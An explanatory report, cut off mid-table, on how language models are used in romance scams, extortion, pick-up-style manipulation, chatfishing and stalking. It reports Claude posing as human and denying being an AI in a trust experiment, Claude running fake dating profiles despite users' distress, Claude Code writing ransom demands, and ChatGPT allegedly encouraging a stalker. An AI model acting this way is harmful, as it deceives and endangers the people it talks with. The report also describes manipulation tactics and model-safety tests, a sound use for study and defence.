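Between 2022 and 2025, Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in scam operations and five victims. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level scammers, mostly survivors of trafficking. The other 30 had more senior or specialised roles, such as team leader, money launderer and AI specialist. The researchers found them through charities, survivor networks and contacts in the field. The sample is therefore not random, but there is no list of scam workers from which to draw a random sample.

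In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff contacted scam victims and built trust with them. The rest were managers who handled extracting the money, laundering it and running technical systems. The researchers worked this out from staffing data that personnel managers confirmed and floor plans that trafficking victims had sketched. They apply the 87% figure to the whole industry, but one division is not enough evidence for that. The general pattern is easier to accept, because insiders consistently said that low-level workers made contact and built trust, then passed the victim to more senior staff.

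From late 2024 the interviews also covered AI. All 34 people interviewed in this period said they used ChatGPT in their daily work, and 30 mentioned accessing it through a VPN, which hides a user's location. Managers had told workers to avoid Chinese models for fear of government surveillance. Workers routinely copied text in and out of ChatGPT to translate, to polish rough drafts into a particular style, and to draft replies based on the conversation so far. Fewer than 35% described attempts at automation, such as having one worker use the model's replies to answer several targets at once.

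In Reuters' *ChatGPT was used to help scammers do their thing*, a man named Okindo says he worked with hundreds of other forced labourers in KK Park, a compound in Myanmar, and that many of them used the free version of ChatGPT. Reuters could not confirm every detail of his story. Insurance Journal's *ChatGPT Was Used ‘to Help Scammers Do Their Thing’* (2025) adds that he posed as a wealthy investor and wrote to American estate agents he found on property websites. His bosses wanted at least two agents a day to pay a deposit.

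Some compounds use software made for scamming. *Deceptive by Design* (Di Girolamo, 2026), written for C4ADS, a non-profit that investigates security threats, examines two sets of tools that scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines had used. One set, KT Smart Translation, connects to the user's social media accounts and translates conversations in over 100 languages. It also includes a role-play chatbot, built on GPT-4, that users can give information about a particular industry. Di Girolamo suggests this may let a worker with little education pose as a specialist.

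A program in the other set, SCRM Champion, generated automatic replies and let scammers pass targets to one another. A companion program, CloudSeven, took random screenshots of employees' desktops and used AI to analyse their behaviour. It also tracked emotional shifts in the targets' replies, probably to check whether workers were meeting their quotas. The company behind this set closed in December 2025 and said that hackers had compromised its systems.

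Such tools let one worker reach an enormous number of people. The Associated Press's *US tech powers global scam industry* (2026) describes Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, an Indian man held captive in a Myanmar compound, who posed as a 28-year-old Singaporean called Ella. He had four days to make each target fall in love, and said he chatted with more than 100 people on a typical shift while supervisors walked between the desks with electric batons. According to records he smuggled out, he targeted about 50,000 people in a month. That is more than 1,600 a day, so most of them could not have received much more than an opening message.

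### Why people still do much of the work

By the end of their interviews, Gressel and colleagues had heard of models automating first contact, but not of any operation that had automated the whole trust-building stage or the whole scam, though full automation might be expected if most of the work is scripted text.

Senior staff kept the final stage for themselves because by then a team may have spent weeks on one victim, and a clumsy answer to a sudden doubt could undo that work. The person in charge has to improvise, judge how frightened or hopeful the victim is, adjust the figures on the fake trading site, and arrange for the money to disappear. Insiders consistently described this work as too important to delegate to a machine. They did not object to using a model as an assistant, and the mentors in Operation Date Bait used one that way.

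Cost was the obstacle to automating the earlier stages. Developers usually charge for access to a model by the amount of text, and with thousands of conversations the bill adds up over weeks of chat, partly because the software has to send the model a record of earlier messages for every reply. Insiders said that trafficked workers were still cheaper. The compounds keep this labour cheap by charging workers inflated prices for basic amenities and holding them in debt. Members of the Poipet network kept records of employees' debts, fines and salary deductions, and some used ChatGPT for this paperwork.

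The comparison leaves out some of the costs of holding captives, such as guards, dormitories and protection by local officials. A compound is also easier to raid than a rented server. Gressel and colleagues expect falling prices and police pressure to make full automation inevitable. Falling prices seem more likely to have that effect than police pressure, because operators have so far responded to raids by building more compounds. The Associated Press counted at least 25 new ones in Myanmar after a crackdown in late 2025.

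The clearest case of automated conversation so far comes from an operation without a captive workforce. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a studio in China that built more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human. About three quarters of the profiles users saw were characters run by Claude. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 of these characters talking with at least 25,000 people and exchanging roughly 2.36 million messages with them, or fewer than 100 per person.

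The studio paid real people, recruited by invitation, to do what Claude could not, such as appear on a live video call or follow a user back on social media. Their main purpose was to make the apps look authentic, which helped Claude pass as human. They wrote little themselves, because another model offered them three replies to choose from. In the compounds, by contrast, people do the chatting with a model's help.

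Users paid for in-app coins to keep matching and chatting, so the characters never had to talk anyone into a large transfer, as they would in a full romance-baiting scam. The studio earned money from the trust stage alone. In a small number of the conversations that Anthropic sampled, users had disclosed serious illness or acute distress, and Claude mentioned the harm in its reasoning but went on playing the character.

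All of these cases still involved human scammers. A model has replaced most of the writers in one large dating fraud, but in the investment scams people still persuaded the victims to hand over their money. Ari Redbord of TRM Labs, a company that traces cryptocurrency, told the Associated Press that the world may be heading towards scams with no human scammers.

### A seven-day test of trust

The low cost of using a model doesn't help a scammer if targets trust it less than they would a person. Gressel and colleagues tested whether people trust a model less by having 22 participants each chat on WhatsApp for seven days with two partners, one human and one a model. The researchers told participants that both partners were human and that the study was about how people form relationships online.

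Both partners used invented life stories and followed a seven-day plan drawn from scam playbooks and victims' chats, but they kept the conversation platonic. The human partners came from the first author's university, had six hours of training and chatted as part of their ordinary work duties. The model partner was mainly Claude 3.7 Sonnet, inside a program that delayed its replies, split them into short messages and restarted the conversation after long silences. GPT-4o summarised each day's conversation so that the model partner would remember it. The model followed instructions to deny being an AI.

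At the end, participants filled in three questionnaires about each partner, on personal trust, trust in online communication and sense of connection. The model's combined scores were significantly higher (p = 0.007), meaning that if there were no real difference, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about seven times in a thousand. The advantage was clearest for emotional trust (p = 0.004). The model also scored higher on reliability and online trust, but those differences could plausibly be due to chance.

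Participants sent between 70% and 80% of their messages to the model. One described it as a very good listener, and another found its company "almost addictive". Several doubted at times that it was human, usually because it seemed to know so much, but nearly all of them decided that it was. Even when it forgot a participant's name, it apologized for being forgetful and went undetected. When the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which one.

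On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The model persuaded 46% of the 22 participants (about 10 people) and the human partner 18% (about 4). Because every participant received both requests, a proper test has to compare how many installed only the model's app with how many installed only the human's. The difference is significant at the usual 5% level only if all four people who installed the human's app also installed the model's. The apps also differed. The human recommended a puzzle game and the model a productivity tool, which may have appealed more to university people.

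The trust result is more reliable, but it compares a model with amateurs. The human partners lacked a scam worker's months of practice and fear of punishment, and Gressel and colleagues accept that real scammers would probably do better. The human partners also wrote without a model's help, whereas workers in the compounds now use ChatGPT as they chat. The experiment did not test whether a model alone does better than a worker using one, which a criminal group would need to know when deciding whether to automate.

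The study's setting helped both partners, since participants had to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each, while a real target can stop answering at any time. Ten of the 32 people who started the main study dropped out. Gressel and colleagues argue that a university sample probably knows more about technology than typical victims do, so the danger to others may be greater. They may be right, but participants in a university study also have good reason to think their partners are safe. Installing a free app at a friend's suggestion is also a much smaller step than sending him one's savings.

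The experiment is good evidence that a model can keep up a false identity for a week and be better liked than a well-meaning colleague with a script. It is much weaker evidence about whether replacing scam workers with models would bring in more money.

### Losses

The large figures for losses cover all fraud, with or without AI. Di Girolamo puts reported losses in the United States at $5.9 billion in 2021 and $12.5 billion in 2024. Associated Press cites an estimate of nearly $200 billion for 2024 from the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. The estimate is presumably higher because it includes victims who never report the fraud, many of them out of shame. Reported losses more than doubled over a period that includes the release of ChatGPT, but much else changed in those years, and the totals cannot show how much of the rise was due to language models.

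Figures for particular operations are more relevant but less certain. TRM Labs traced tens of millions of dollars to scammers who had bought AI-based software, though they might have taken much of it without the software. Messages from Operation Date Bait suggested that it worked on hundreds of targets at a time and took in thousands of dollars a day. The Poipet network may also have dealt with hundreds of targets, some of whom lost thousands. OpenAI could not verify the claims about either operation, which come from the scammers' own messages, and workers with quotas have reason to exaggerate to their supervisors.

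The same records contain many failures. In OpenAI's 2025 case, some conversations ended with the target calling it a scam or asking to be left alone. No one has yet compared similar scammers working with and without a model, so the safest conclusion is that models have made it cheaper to write to more people in more languages. It is unknown whether scammers now earn more from each conversation.

### False police officers

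Scammers who use fear can succeed with a single message, without spending weeks building affection. Some members of the Poipet network posed as law enforcement officers and told targets that they had to pay fines for serious crimes. They used ChatGPT to help create the fake officers and forged legal notices, and demanded screenshots of the transfers as proof of payment.

The senders had no power to arrest anyone, so the threat relied on deception, but a recipient who believed it faced much the same choice as someone under a real threat, to pay or to risk prison. Such fraud is easier to resist than most coercion, because one call to a real police station ends the threat. It is also easier to repeat, because the scammers need only the target's telephone number. They have to keep the recipient from making that call to the police, so a demand for immediate payment or secrecy is a useful warning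 sign.

### Extortion with stolen data

Extortionists have more leverage when they hold real secrets. Anthropic's 2025 report describes a criminal who used Claude Code, a version of Claude that can run programs, to break into organisations and steal their data. The attacks may have affected at least 17 organisations in one month, including hospitals, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. The criminal threatened to publish the data instead of locking the victims' computers.

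After helping with the theft, Claude analysed the stolen financial records to suggest how much each organisation could pay. It then wrote ransom notes that included the victim's exact financial figures, its number of employees and threats based on its industry's regulations. The notes appeared when the victim's machines started up, and set deadlines of 48 to 72 hours, with penalties that rose over time. The demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, though Anthropic says some were higher. The notes printed in its report are simulations, so outsiders cannot judge how frightening the originals were.

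Claude supplied part of the threat as well as its wording. Unlike a blackmailer with a photograph, someone who has stolen thousands of files from a hospital he knows nothing about doesn't yet know what his victim fears. Finding out used to mean reading the files, which took time and some knowledge of the business. Claude read them for him. It also produced "profit plans" with other ways to make money from each theft, including extorting individuals whose data was in the files. A charity's donor, for example, could then receive a demand over a breach she had never heard of.

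Anthropic's 2026 report describes less use of the model for writing. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to leak it, used Claude mainly to find ways into systems and copy their data. In one case they took more than a terabyte from a technology company, including millions of payment card records. They put the stolen material on a public website to press the company to pay, so the wording of the demand hardly mattered.

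### Sextortion

Sextortion is blackmail in which the sender threatens to show sexual images of the victim to their family, friends or employer unless the victim pays or sends more images. Image generators and language models contribute to it in different ways, so evidence about one doesn't apply to the other.

Extortionists can use an image generator to turn an ordinary photograph into an explicit fake. The FBI warned in June 2023 that offenders were doing this with pictures from social media and using the results for sextortion. People who have never sent an intimate picture can now be targets, and they have reason to be afraid because those who receive the fake may believe it is real.

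A language model could also help a sextortionist pose as an attractive stranger to obtain real pictures, and then write the threat. In the company cases described here, romance scammers used models for affectionate chat under a false name, and the data thief used one to write threats with a deadline. None of these cases involves a sextortionist using generated text, so they show that this is possible but not how often it happens.

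The text probably matters most in the first part, when the offender has to persuade a stranger to send an intimate picture. This takes the same kind of patient, attentive and fluent messages that made the model popular in the seven-day experiment. The threat needs little skill, since a crude message is enough when it arrives with the picture and a list of the victim's relatives. Paying does not remove the danger, because the offender still has the picture and now knows that the victim will pay.

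## Seduction advice in the style of pick-up artists

Pick-up artists are men, mostly heterosexual, who study and teach techniques for seducing women. Unlike romance scammers, who want money, they want sex or a relationship and intend to meet the woman in person.

Pick-up guides go back at least to Eric Weber's *How to Pick Up Girls!* of 1970. In the late 1980s, Ross Jeffries began teaching "speed seduction", based on neuro-linguistic programming, a pseudoscience about the influence of language on the mind. One of his students founded an internet newsgroup in 1994 where men exchanged techniques, and Neil Strauss's bestseller *The Game* popularized them in 2005. Later printings of its sequel included scripts for conversations with women, so men were using lines written by other people long before language models could write them.

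Much of what pick-up artists teach is harmless advice about confidence, grooming and conversation. Researchers at McGill University found that men joined the community to make up for social difficulties and learned useful skills there, though they also acknowledged a dark side.

### The main tactics

The best-known tactic is the neg, a backhanded compliment meant to lower a woman's confidence so that she wants the man's approval. Of the eight manipulative cues, it comes closest to doubt in perception, which includes doubt about one's own abilities. The neg is deceptive even as described by Erik von Markovik, the instructor who popularised the term. He says that it isn't an insult and merely shows that the man isn't trying to impress the woman, when in fact he is.

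Alternating warmth with withdrawal is meant to make a woman work to win back attention. None of the eight cues covers this tactic, because it lies in the sequence of messages, each of which is friendly or merely late.

Invented scarcity is easier to classify. Pick-up artists teach the "false time constraint", in which a man pretends he has to leave soon. They say it stops him from seeming needy, but it is also false urgency. In a text message, he might claim tonight is his only free evening for weeks.

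Pick-up artists call a woman's unwillingness to have sex "last minute resistance" and treat it as an obstacle to overcome. Their tactics range from reassurance to callous manipulation and rape. Making her feel guilty for refusing is manipulative, and frightening her into giving in is coercive.

There is little research on whether the tactics work. The psychologist Petra Boynton has said there is "no evidence of effectiveness" for any of the claims. In a 2012 review, Nathan Oesch and Igor Miklousic found some support in psychology for many of the community's principles, such as building rapport. The two views are compatible, since evidence that rapport helps doesn't show that negs do. Instructors' success stories are also weak evidence, because almost any method will produce some successes if it is tried often enough. Strauss describes a man who approached women 125 times in one day.

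The effects of pressure are better documented. According to *Exploring Definitions and Prevalence of Verbal Sexual Coercion*, both men and women report that some men get unwilling partners to comply by asking repeatedly, trying to convince them or becoming angry. Some studies suggest that this behaviour can precede forcible rape.

### Chatbots, screenshot readers and coaches

Most people who want help with a dating message can ask a general chatbot. According to ABC News' *AI chatbots hit the dating scene, becoming the lovelorn's modern-day Cyrano* (2026), people who use AI in dating most often use it to draft messages to matches and interpret their replies. *Stuck in the Turing Matrix* (2026) analysed 2,716 posts and comments about AI from a Reddit dating forum, and the top theme was men using AI to write to women.

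Specialised assistants propose replies from a screenshot of the conversation, so the user doesn't have to explain the situation. Scientific American's *So You Fell for a Robot* names Rizz, Winggg and YourMove AI, and cites a report that Rizz had about 1.5 million monthly users. The App Store listing for *RizzGPT* offers to analyse a chat for tone and "interest level" and to write replies in a style such as playful, smooth or direct. It also says that the app is "not about fake messages", although users can send its replies unedited. The woman whose messages a user uploads has usually not agreed to share them with the app.

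Dating companies now offer their own help. Hinge's tool encourages users to improve their answers to profile questions but doesn't write them, and Tinder released a game in which users practise flirting with an AI.

Coaching bots built by pick-up instructors are much harder to document. One dating coach on YouTube ran the same exchanges through three chatbots and recommended ChatGPT, so instructors may have little reason to build their own. 404 Media's *Men Use Fake Livestream Apps With AI Audiences to Hit on Women* describes the nearest case, an app called Parallel Live that makes a phone appear to be broadcasting to thousands of viewers, with AI-generated comments that respond to what the user says aloud. An influencer who sells an e-book on picking up women promoted it with a video in which a woman leaves a bar with him after seeing his supposed audience. The app deceives people about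 the user's status, and the generated text only makes the fake broadcast more convincing. The promotional videos may be staged, so they are poor evidence that the trick works.

### The incel-themed chatbot

OpenAI lets users build customised versions of ChatGPT. In *OpenAI featured chatbot is pushing extreme surgeries to "subhuman" men*, White reports finding one called Looksmaxxing GPT at number six in the "Lifestyle" section of OpenAI's listing. It rated men's faces on a scale from forums for incels ("involuntary celibates"), men who blame women for their lack of sex and relationships. It classed one man as "subhuman" and recommended at least eight procedures, including jaw implants, with facial surgery costing up to $200,000. It also told users that women are by nature always looking for men of higher status and that modern dating is rigged against ordinary men.

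OpenAI said it reviewed featured chatbots using automated and human checks. According to White, OpenAI at first refused to act on reports about this chatbot and later took it down.

The chatbot's advice contradicts that of pick-up artists, who teach that an ordinary man can succeed with the right words. The rating scale takes part of its name from PUAhate, a forum whose members despised the pick-up industry as well as women. In Queer Majority's *Dating Apps Are Rolling Out "AI Wingmen." What Could Go Wrong?*, a moderator of the Reddit forum The Red Pill similarly says that a man who uses words to get women is playing their game. This is only one forum's position, but it suggests that the men most hostile to women may not be the most eager users of AI-written flirtation. In White's account, the chatbot wrote no messages to women. It mainly endangered the man using it, though someone who accepts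 its view of women may ask another model for crueller messages.

### Surveys of AI use in dating

Companies that sell dating services or security software commissioned most of the surveys. In a 2025 survey by the dating company Match and the Kinsey Institute, a research centre on sexuality, 26% of US singles said they used AI in dating. The 333% increase reported in headlines was from a base of 6%, according to Global Dating Insights' *Match Releases 13th Annual 'Singles in America' Study*.

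More recent figures are higher. Global Dating Insights' *Arrows Survey* reports that 54% of 1,008 US singles had used AI for some aspect of dating by February 2026. Arrows, the matchmaking service that ran the survey, counted planning dates and polishing profiles as well as writing messages. Women were more likely than men to use AI for analysing chats and getting advice (52% against 39%) and less likely to use it for pick-up lines (27% against 41%). Axios' *Match Group says singles want AI help* (2026) describes a survey by Match's parent company in which about 64% of some 1,000 US singles aged 18 to 39 said AI helped them with tasks such as starting conversations. FHM India's *Half of India's singles now let AI check their dating texts* (2026) reports that 51.2% of 8,240 urban Indian singles surveyed by the dating app Aisle run messages through AI before sending them.

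The surveys leave little doubt that AI help with dating has become common. They don't show how much of it is manipulative, because they count a man as a user whether he asks for a joke or a neg.

### Five requests

Suppose a shy man matches with a woman on a dating app and asks a model how to start a conversation. The model suggests asking about something in her profile and lets him practise. This doesn't mislead her or weaken her judgement. One woman told ABC News that she used chatbots this way because she finds it hard to start conversations on apps, though not in person.

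Next he asks the model to make a dull message about himself more flattering. If the facts stay true, the model is helping him choose which ones to mention and how to phrase them. People on dating apps expect this and can allow for it.

He then gives the model her profile and asks it to claim, falsely, that he shares her interests. At this step the help becomes manipulation, because he is deliberately giving her a false reason to like him. Her decision to meet him may be sensible, but it rests on something he made up. A defender of pick-up artists once called their methods no more deceptive than push-up bras or going to the gym. That comparison fits the flattering rewrite better. A woman knows that people dress up for dates, but she has no particular reason to suspect that a man has made up his love of her favourite author. The deception may do no more harm than waste her evening, which would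 make it a minor wrong.

A plan to lower a woman's confidence is manipulative even if every remark in it is accurate, because it works by making her think less of herself so that the man's approval matters more to her. Friendly teasing can use the same words, but a user who asks for such a plan states its purpose.

Finally, she says no, and he asks the model for a message that will change her mind. A single reply that accepts her answer and wishes her well puts no pressure on her. A series of messages designed to wear her down is manipulation, and it becomes coercion once he threatens her or makes her afraid of what he will do if she refuses again. Research on verbal sexual coercion defines coercion more broadly, to include persistent asking. The broader definition makes sense because a woman alone with a man who won't accept her answer may not know whether he is dangerous. A sycophantic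 model makes this step worse if it accepts his claim that she doesn't really mean no.

A model can recognise the last two requests more easily than the third, because it can't check whether he really loves climbing.

### Chatfishing

Journalists call the hidden use of AI to chat with a match "chatfishing", after "catfishing", the use of an entirely fake identity. On one view, chatfishing is deceptive even when every statement is true and the sender only wanted help with shyness. Before two people meet, their messages are most of what they know about each other, and a woman who enjoys a man's wit will assume it is his.

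In *ChatGPT, help me draft a breakup text*, Wang and Luppi (2026) collected 131 public posts, videos and articles about the use of AI between romantic partners. One woman discovered that ChatGPT had written every card her husband gave her and every apology he had made for months. Another said she felt "tricked and betrayed" because she had been open about her feelings and received generated answers. Wang and Luppi call such a relationship a "covert triad", in which only one partner knows there is a third participant. They apply the term when the model interprets the partner and suggests what to say and why, but not when it only corrects spelling.

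Defenders reply that people have always had help with love letters. One commenter compared using AI to choosing a nice greeting card, since it's the thought that counts, and others said that the feelings were their own and only the wording came from the model. A woman told ABC News that she would prefer an AI-written farewell to silence from someone she had dated a few times. Recipients may also be less naive than the objection assumes. *'Chatfishing' Is Becoming a Thing on Dating Apps* (Fike, 2026) cites a survey by the security company Norton in which 60% of online daters suspected that a match had already sent them AI-written messages.

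The greeting-card comparison fails in one respect, because everyone can see that a card is printed. The Norton figure doesn't settle the matter either, since someone who suspects that a few of her matches use AI may still trust the one she likes. A better test of deception is whether the sender deliberately creates a false belief about himself that matters to her. Concealment alone is too broad a test, because it would count people who ask a friend to check a message as deceivers. A borrowed opening line rarely creates such a belief, but weeks of borrowed wit usually do, and so does denying the use of AI when she asks.

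*What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026) reports that readers were more likely than writers to think that AI use should be disclosed, so senders may not be the best judges of what to reveal. Wang and Luppi cite a 2026 experiment by Fan and colleagues in which AI involvement made intimate messages seem less effortful and authentic, and a brief disclosure only partly reversed this effect.

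Wang and Luppi collected complaints that are among the few accounts of harm from particular generated messages, using searches that favoured hidden and disputed uses. The complaints describe hurt and lost trust, mostly in existing relationships. Hardly any documented case links a more serious harm, such as unwanted sex, to a particular script that a model wrote. It is also unclear whether senders benefit. Scientific American found no studies showing whether chatfishers get more dates. One Russian programmer used ChatGPT to automate conversations with more than 5,000 women on Tinder, which led to over 100 dates and a marriage, but his success may owe more to the number of women he contacted than to the quality of the messages.

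### How models answer such requests

In *Agentic Relationship Harm*, Tan, Igarashi and Echizen (2026) tested a Llama 3.2 model running on a local computer. Of their 110 requests, 55 came from people trying to manipulate someone and 55 from possible victims seeking advice. The manipulators wanted, for example, to keep someone emotionally dependent or to make a false story more believable. The model gave harmful help with 69% of the manipulators' requests according to GPT-4o-mini, and 36% according to GPT-5.4, a newer judge.

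Much of this gap probably comes from how hard the answers are to judge. When people labelled a sample of them, any two labellers agreed on average 81% of the time about whether an answer gave harmful help, and 98% of the time about whether it was a refusal. In one borderline request, the user wanted to regain control of a conversation with someone who was pulling away. The model's answer didn't suggest coercion, but it partly treated control as a reasonable aim.

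*HRGuard* (Tan, Igarashi and Echizen, 2026) extended the test to eight models and 1,000 conversations, half of them with manipulators whose requests escalated over five turns. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the models gave harmful help in 72% to 92% of the manipulators' conversations. The rate of harmful help again depended heavily on the judge. Across all conversations, including those with victims, it averaged 41% with GPT-4o-mini and 9% with a small Qwen model.

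Neither test included ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, the chatbots that daters most often mention. The longer test also focused on topics such as isolation and obtaining money, so it provides more evidence about the later steps in the series above than about feigned interests.

Tan and colleagues also built a guard that keeps a running total of risk. It scores each turn and adds 85% of the previous total, then stops the conversation if one turn scores at least 5 or the total reaches 6. Three turns in a row scoring 3 would give totals of 3, 5.55 and about 7.7, so the guard would stop the conversation at the third turn even though no single turn scored 5. When applied to the models' answers, the guard cut harmful help to manipulators from an average of 79% to 10%.

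The running total added little, because scoring each turn separately gave similar results. The guard usually intervened by the second turn, which suggests that the test conversations became openly manipulative much sooner than a patient sender's would. The main results also relied on giving the guard labels that identified the manipulators. Without those labels, it wrongly blocked between 5% and 8% of the conversations with victims in the two models tested this way.

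## Coercive control, stalking and harassment

Romance scammers block their victims once the money runs out, but abusive partners and stalkers want obedience or attention, so they have no such stopping point. They also target one particular person, whom they often know far better than a scammer could.

### Evan Stark's account

The sociologist Evan Stark drew together decades of feminist work on partner violence in a 2007 book on coercive control. *A Kiss Delivered as a Punch* (Gampe, Jeffries and Rathus, 2024) reports that Stark regarded coercive control as a condition of entrapment. An abuser creates it by combining coercive tactics, such as violence and threats, with controlling ones, such as isolating his partner, exploiting her and regulating her daily life. These tactics reinforce each other. A woman who has lost touch with her friends and has no money of her own finds it harder to leave,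 so a threat she might once have walked away from now works. Coercive control can occur without physical violence, and if there has been an assault in the past, a look may be enough to threaten her.

The tactics differ from one relationship to the next, because the abuser aims them at his victim's particular weak points and adjusts them by trial and error. Gampe and colleagues interviewed 18 Australians whose female partners had abused them. One, whom they call Rebecca, had lost a close friend in a crash involving drink driving. When she refused sex, her girlfriend threatened to drive drunk. A stranger would not have known to make that threat, and many other people would have found it less frightening. (Stark wrote mainly about men who dominate women. The interviews show that the same tactics occur between women, though a small sample of volunteers can't show how often.)

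Kind messages can be part of the pattern too. In love-bombing, an abuser starts with constant flattery, gifts and declarations of lifelong love, and later withdraws the affection or mixes it with cruelty. The early messages may look like those of any infatuated person. Stark argues that the harm lies in the whole course of conduct, and several countries and Australian states have since made such conduct a crime.

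### What a model adds

A language model is probably more useful to an abuser when he and his victim are apart, especially after a separation, when written messages may be his main way of reaching her. If they live together, he controls her largely through what he says and does in person, which doesn't require a model.

A language model can make an abusive man sound calm in messages to his former partner. Angry messages frighten her, but they also give her evidence she can show to a friend, the police or a family court. If a model turns his anger into measured paragraphs about his concern for the children, the messages can still put pressure on her but are weaker evidence of it. If she sends an upset reply, she may then seem to be the unreasonable one.

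A model can also write as much text, in as many versions, as an abuser wants. That makes trial and error easier, though he still has to watch how his victim reacts and describe it to the model.

Generated text may also seem more neutral than the abusive partner who uses it. *Invisible No More* (McGlynn, McDermott and colleagues, 2026), a British report on chatbots and violence against women, cites research in which people trusted AI more than humans even when they knew the AI was flawed. It also notes that women are warier of AI than men are and use it less. A woman may therefore not defer to a chatbot's verdict on her, though her partner and the relatives he shows it to might.

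The model can affect the sender as well. A friend who heard about a man's tenth unanswered message would probably tell him to stop, but a sycophantic model, which he can consult at any hour, may praise his persistence.

### Criminal cases

The best-documented use of chatbots to harass someone is the case of James Florence, a Massachusetts IT professional who stalked more than a dozen women he knew. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Serial Cyberstalker Who Terrorized Women for 16 Years Sentenced to Nine Years* (2025) says he used one woman's name, image and personal details to program at least three chatbots, which held sexually explicit conversations with strangers on several platforms and told them how to contact or find her. The office's earlier statement, *Plymouth Man Agrees to Plead Guilty to a Decade Long Cyberstalking Campaign*, says the chatbots mimicked human conversation by text or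 voice, so some of the strangers may have believed they were talking to her.

These messages put the woman in danger because of what their readers might do, although she neither wrote nor received them. Florence also posted material urging strangers to contact his victims. Some of those strangers demanded real explicit pictures and threatened to send doctored ones to the women's friends, relatives and colleagues.

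Florence pleaded guilty to seven counts of cyberstalking and one of possessing child pornography, and in July 2025 a judge sentenced him to nine years in prison. Much of the conduct covered by the sentence did not involve chatbots, and it began as early as 2008. He hacked into accounts and used more than 60 accounts of his own to impersonate his victims and spread thousands of fake sexual images of them. He created a false persona for another woman with invented sexual preferences, posted her home address and invited strangers to get in touch. This had much the same effect as the chatbots, except that the chatbots could also answer each stranger's questions without his involvement. When he was sentenced, many of his victims were still getting threatening messages from people who had found the material online.

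Brett Dadig, a would-be influencer from near Pittsburgh, appears to have used ChatGPT mainly for encouragement. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Whitehall Borough Resident Charged with Cyberstalking, Interstate Stalking and Threats* (2025) alleges that he harassed 11 women in several states, many of whom he had met at gyms. He is accused of turning up at their homes and workplaces, posting their pictures and locations, and talking publicly about breaking their jaws and fingers. Two of the women obtained protection orders, and he allegedly violated both.

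On his podcast, Dadig called ChatGPT his "therapist" and his "best friend". Court Watch's *ChatGPT Told a Violent Stalker to Embrace the Haters, Indictment Says* quotes the indictment at length. ChatGPT allegedly encouraged him to continue the podcast because it was creating "haters", who would bring in money, and told him they were "building a voice in you that can't be ignored". When he asked about his future wife, it suggested he might meet her at a gym. He said it also advised him to keep messaging women. One of the women he pursued moved and cut her working hours because she feared he would appear at her job.

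Dadig pleaded guilty to 11 counts in March 2026, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Whitehall Borough Resident Pleads Guilty to 11 Counts of Cyberstalking* (2026). WPXI's *Convicted cyberstalker sentenced to years in prison for harassing women online* (2026) reports that a judge sentenced him in October to nearly four years in prison and called his conduct "profound, outrageous, and inexcusable".

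The plea establishes that Dadig stalked these women, but much less about ChatGPT. Ward's *Indictment says accused cyberstalker blames ChatGPT for condoning behavior* shows that the indictment relies partly on Dadig's own claims about what the chatbot said. He may have exaggerated, because he was entertaining an audience and the answers flattered him. TribLive reports that his lawyer told the court he had bipolar disorder and was severely ill at the time, with three hospital stays that autumn. The illness, the audience and the chatbot may all have contributed, and the court did not need to decide how much each did.

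Some of the alleged advice would have been harmless for most people, such as suggesting a gym to a lonely man who hopes to meet a woman who likes exercise. Telling him to keep broadcasting because people are angry with him is harder to defend, whoever he is. ChatGPT did not write the threats in any of these accounts, and Dadig seems to have made them without its help.

*Young Man in Palm Beach Sentenced for Using ChatGPT* (Lopez, 2026) reports that a 25-year-old former financial analyst in Florida allegedly used ChatGPT to plan the kidnapping, sexual assault and murder of his former girlfriend. According to the report, OpenAI alerted the FBI, and a court sentenced him to eight years' probation. *Man Flagged by ChatGPT Pleads Guilty in Stalking Case* (Colton, 2026) reports that he pleaded guilty. The case involves plans more than messages, but it suggests that a company can sometimes notice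 a danger before the intended victim does.

### A lawsuit and journalists' reports

A civil case in California more directly concerns harm done by generated text. OECD's *OpenAI Sued for ChatGPT's Role in Stalking and Harassment* (2026) summarises a woman's claim that ChatGPT reinforced her former partner's delusions during months of stalking. She says he used it to generate reports about her, which he circulated, and that OpenAI failed to restrict his access despite repeated warnings. OpenAI said it was reviewing the lawsuit and had suspended the relevant accounts, according to IBTimes' *Woman Says ChatGPT Helped Her 'Mentally Unstable' Stalker Find Her*. Her claims are allegations, which are much weaker evidence than a guilty plea.

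Similar documents appear inside relationships. 7am's *Weaponising AI*, an episode of an Australian news podcast with the writer Madison Griffiths, describes abusers who feed intimate details about their partners into tools like ChatGPT to produce "performance reviews" that shame and degrade them. Managers write performance reviews about employees, so the format implies that one partner sets the standards and the other has to meet them. It also makes a complaint look like an outside assessment. A man who hands his wife two pages of findings that she is selfish can say that he merely asked a neutral system, which makes the criticism harder to answer than if he had given it as his own opinion.

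An abuser who sends a partner a performance review written by a language model gains by revealing that a model wrote it, whereas a scammer has to hide this. A label identifying machine-written text would therefore help the target of a romance scam, but the partner already knows, and the label may even add to the review's authority.

Futurism's *Poison Tongue* describes a recording of two married women in a moving car with their two young children in the back. The wife in the passenger seat has recently asked for a separation and has been asking her spouse not to fight in front of the children. The driver takes out her phone and asks ChatGPT's voice mode leading questions about the marriage. Its spoken answers berate the passenger, who cannot get out of the car. A recording is better evidence than a recollection of what a chatbot said, and this one also shows that the driver only had to ask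 questions to get the chatbot to produce the criticism.

Futurism's *Stalker's Best Friend* says that by February 2026 the magazine had identified at least ten cases in which a chatbot fed a user's fixation on another person, leading to domestic abuse, harassment or stalking. This figure is a minimum, because reporters learn only of cases that somebody brings to them, and a victim may never find out what her stalker typed. It therefore can't be used to estimate how common such cases are among the nearly one billion people who use ChatGPT each week. The cases also can't show whether these users would have become fixated anyway, as many stalkers did before chatbots existed.

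### Four types of chatbot abuse and a thin literature

Cases like these involve chatbots in quite different ways. McGlynn and colleagues sort them into four types, which can overlap.

| Type | What the chatbot does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot-driven | Starts the abuse without particular prompting | A companion app sends its user unwanted sexual messages |
| Chatbot-enabled | Helps or encourages a user to abuse someone | A user gets advice on stalking a particular woman |
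| Chatbot-simulated | Acts out abuse with the user in role play | A user and a character play out a rape |
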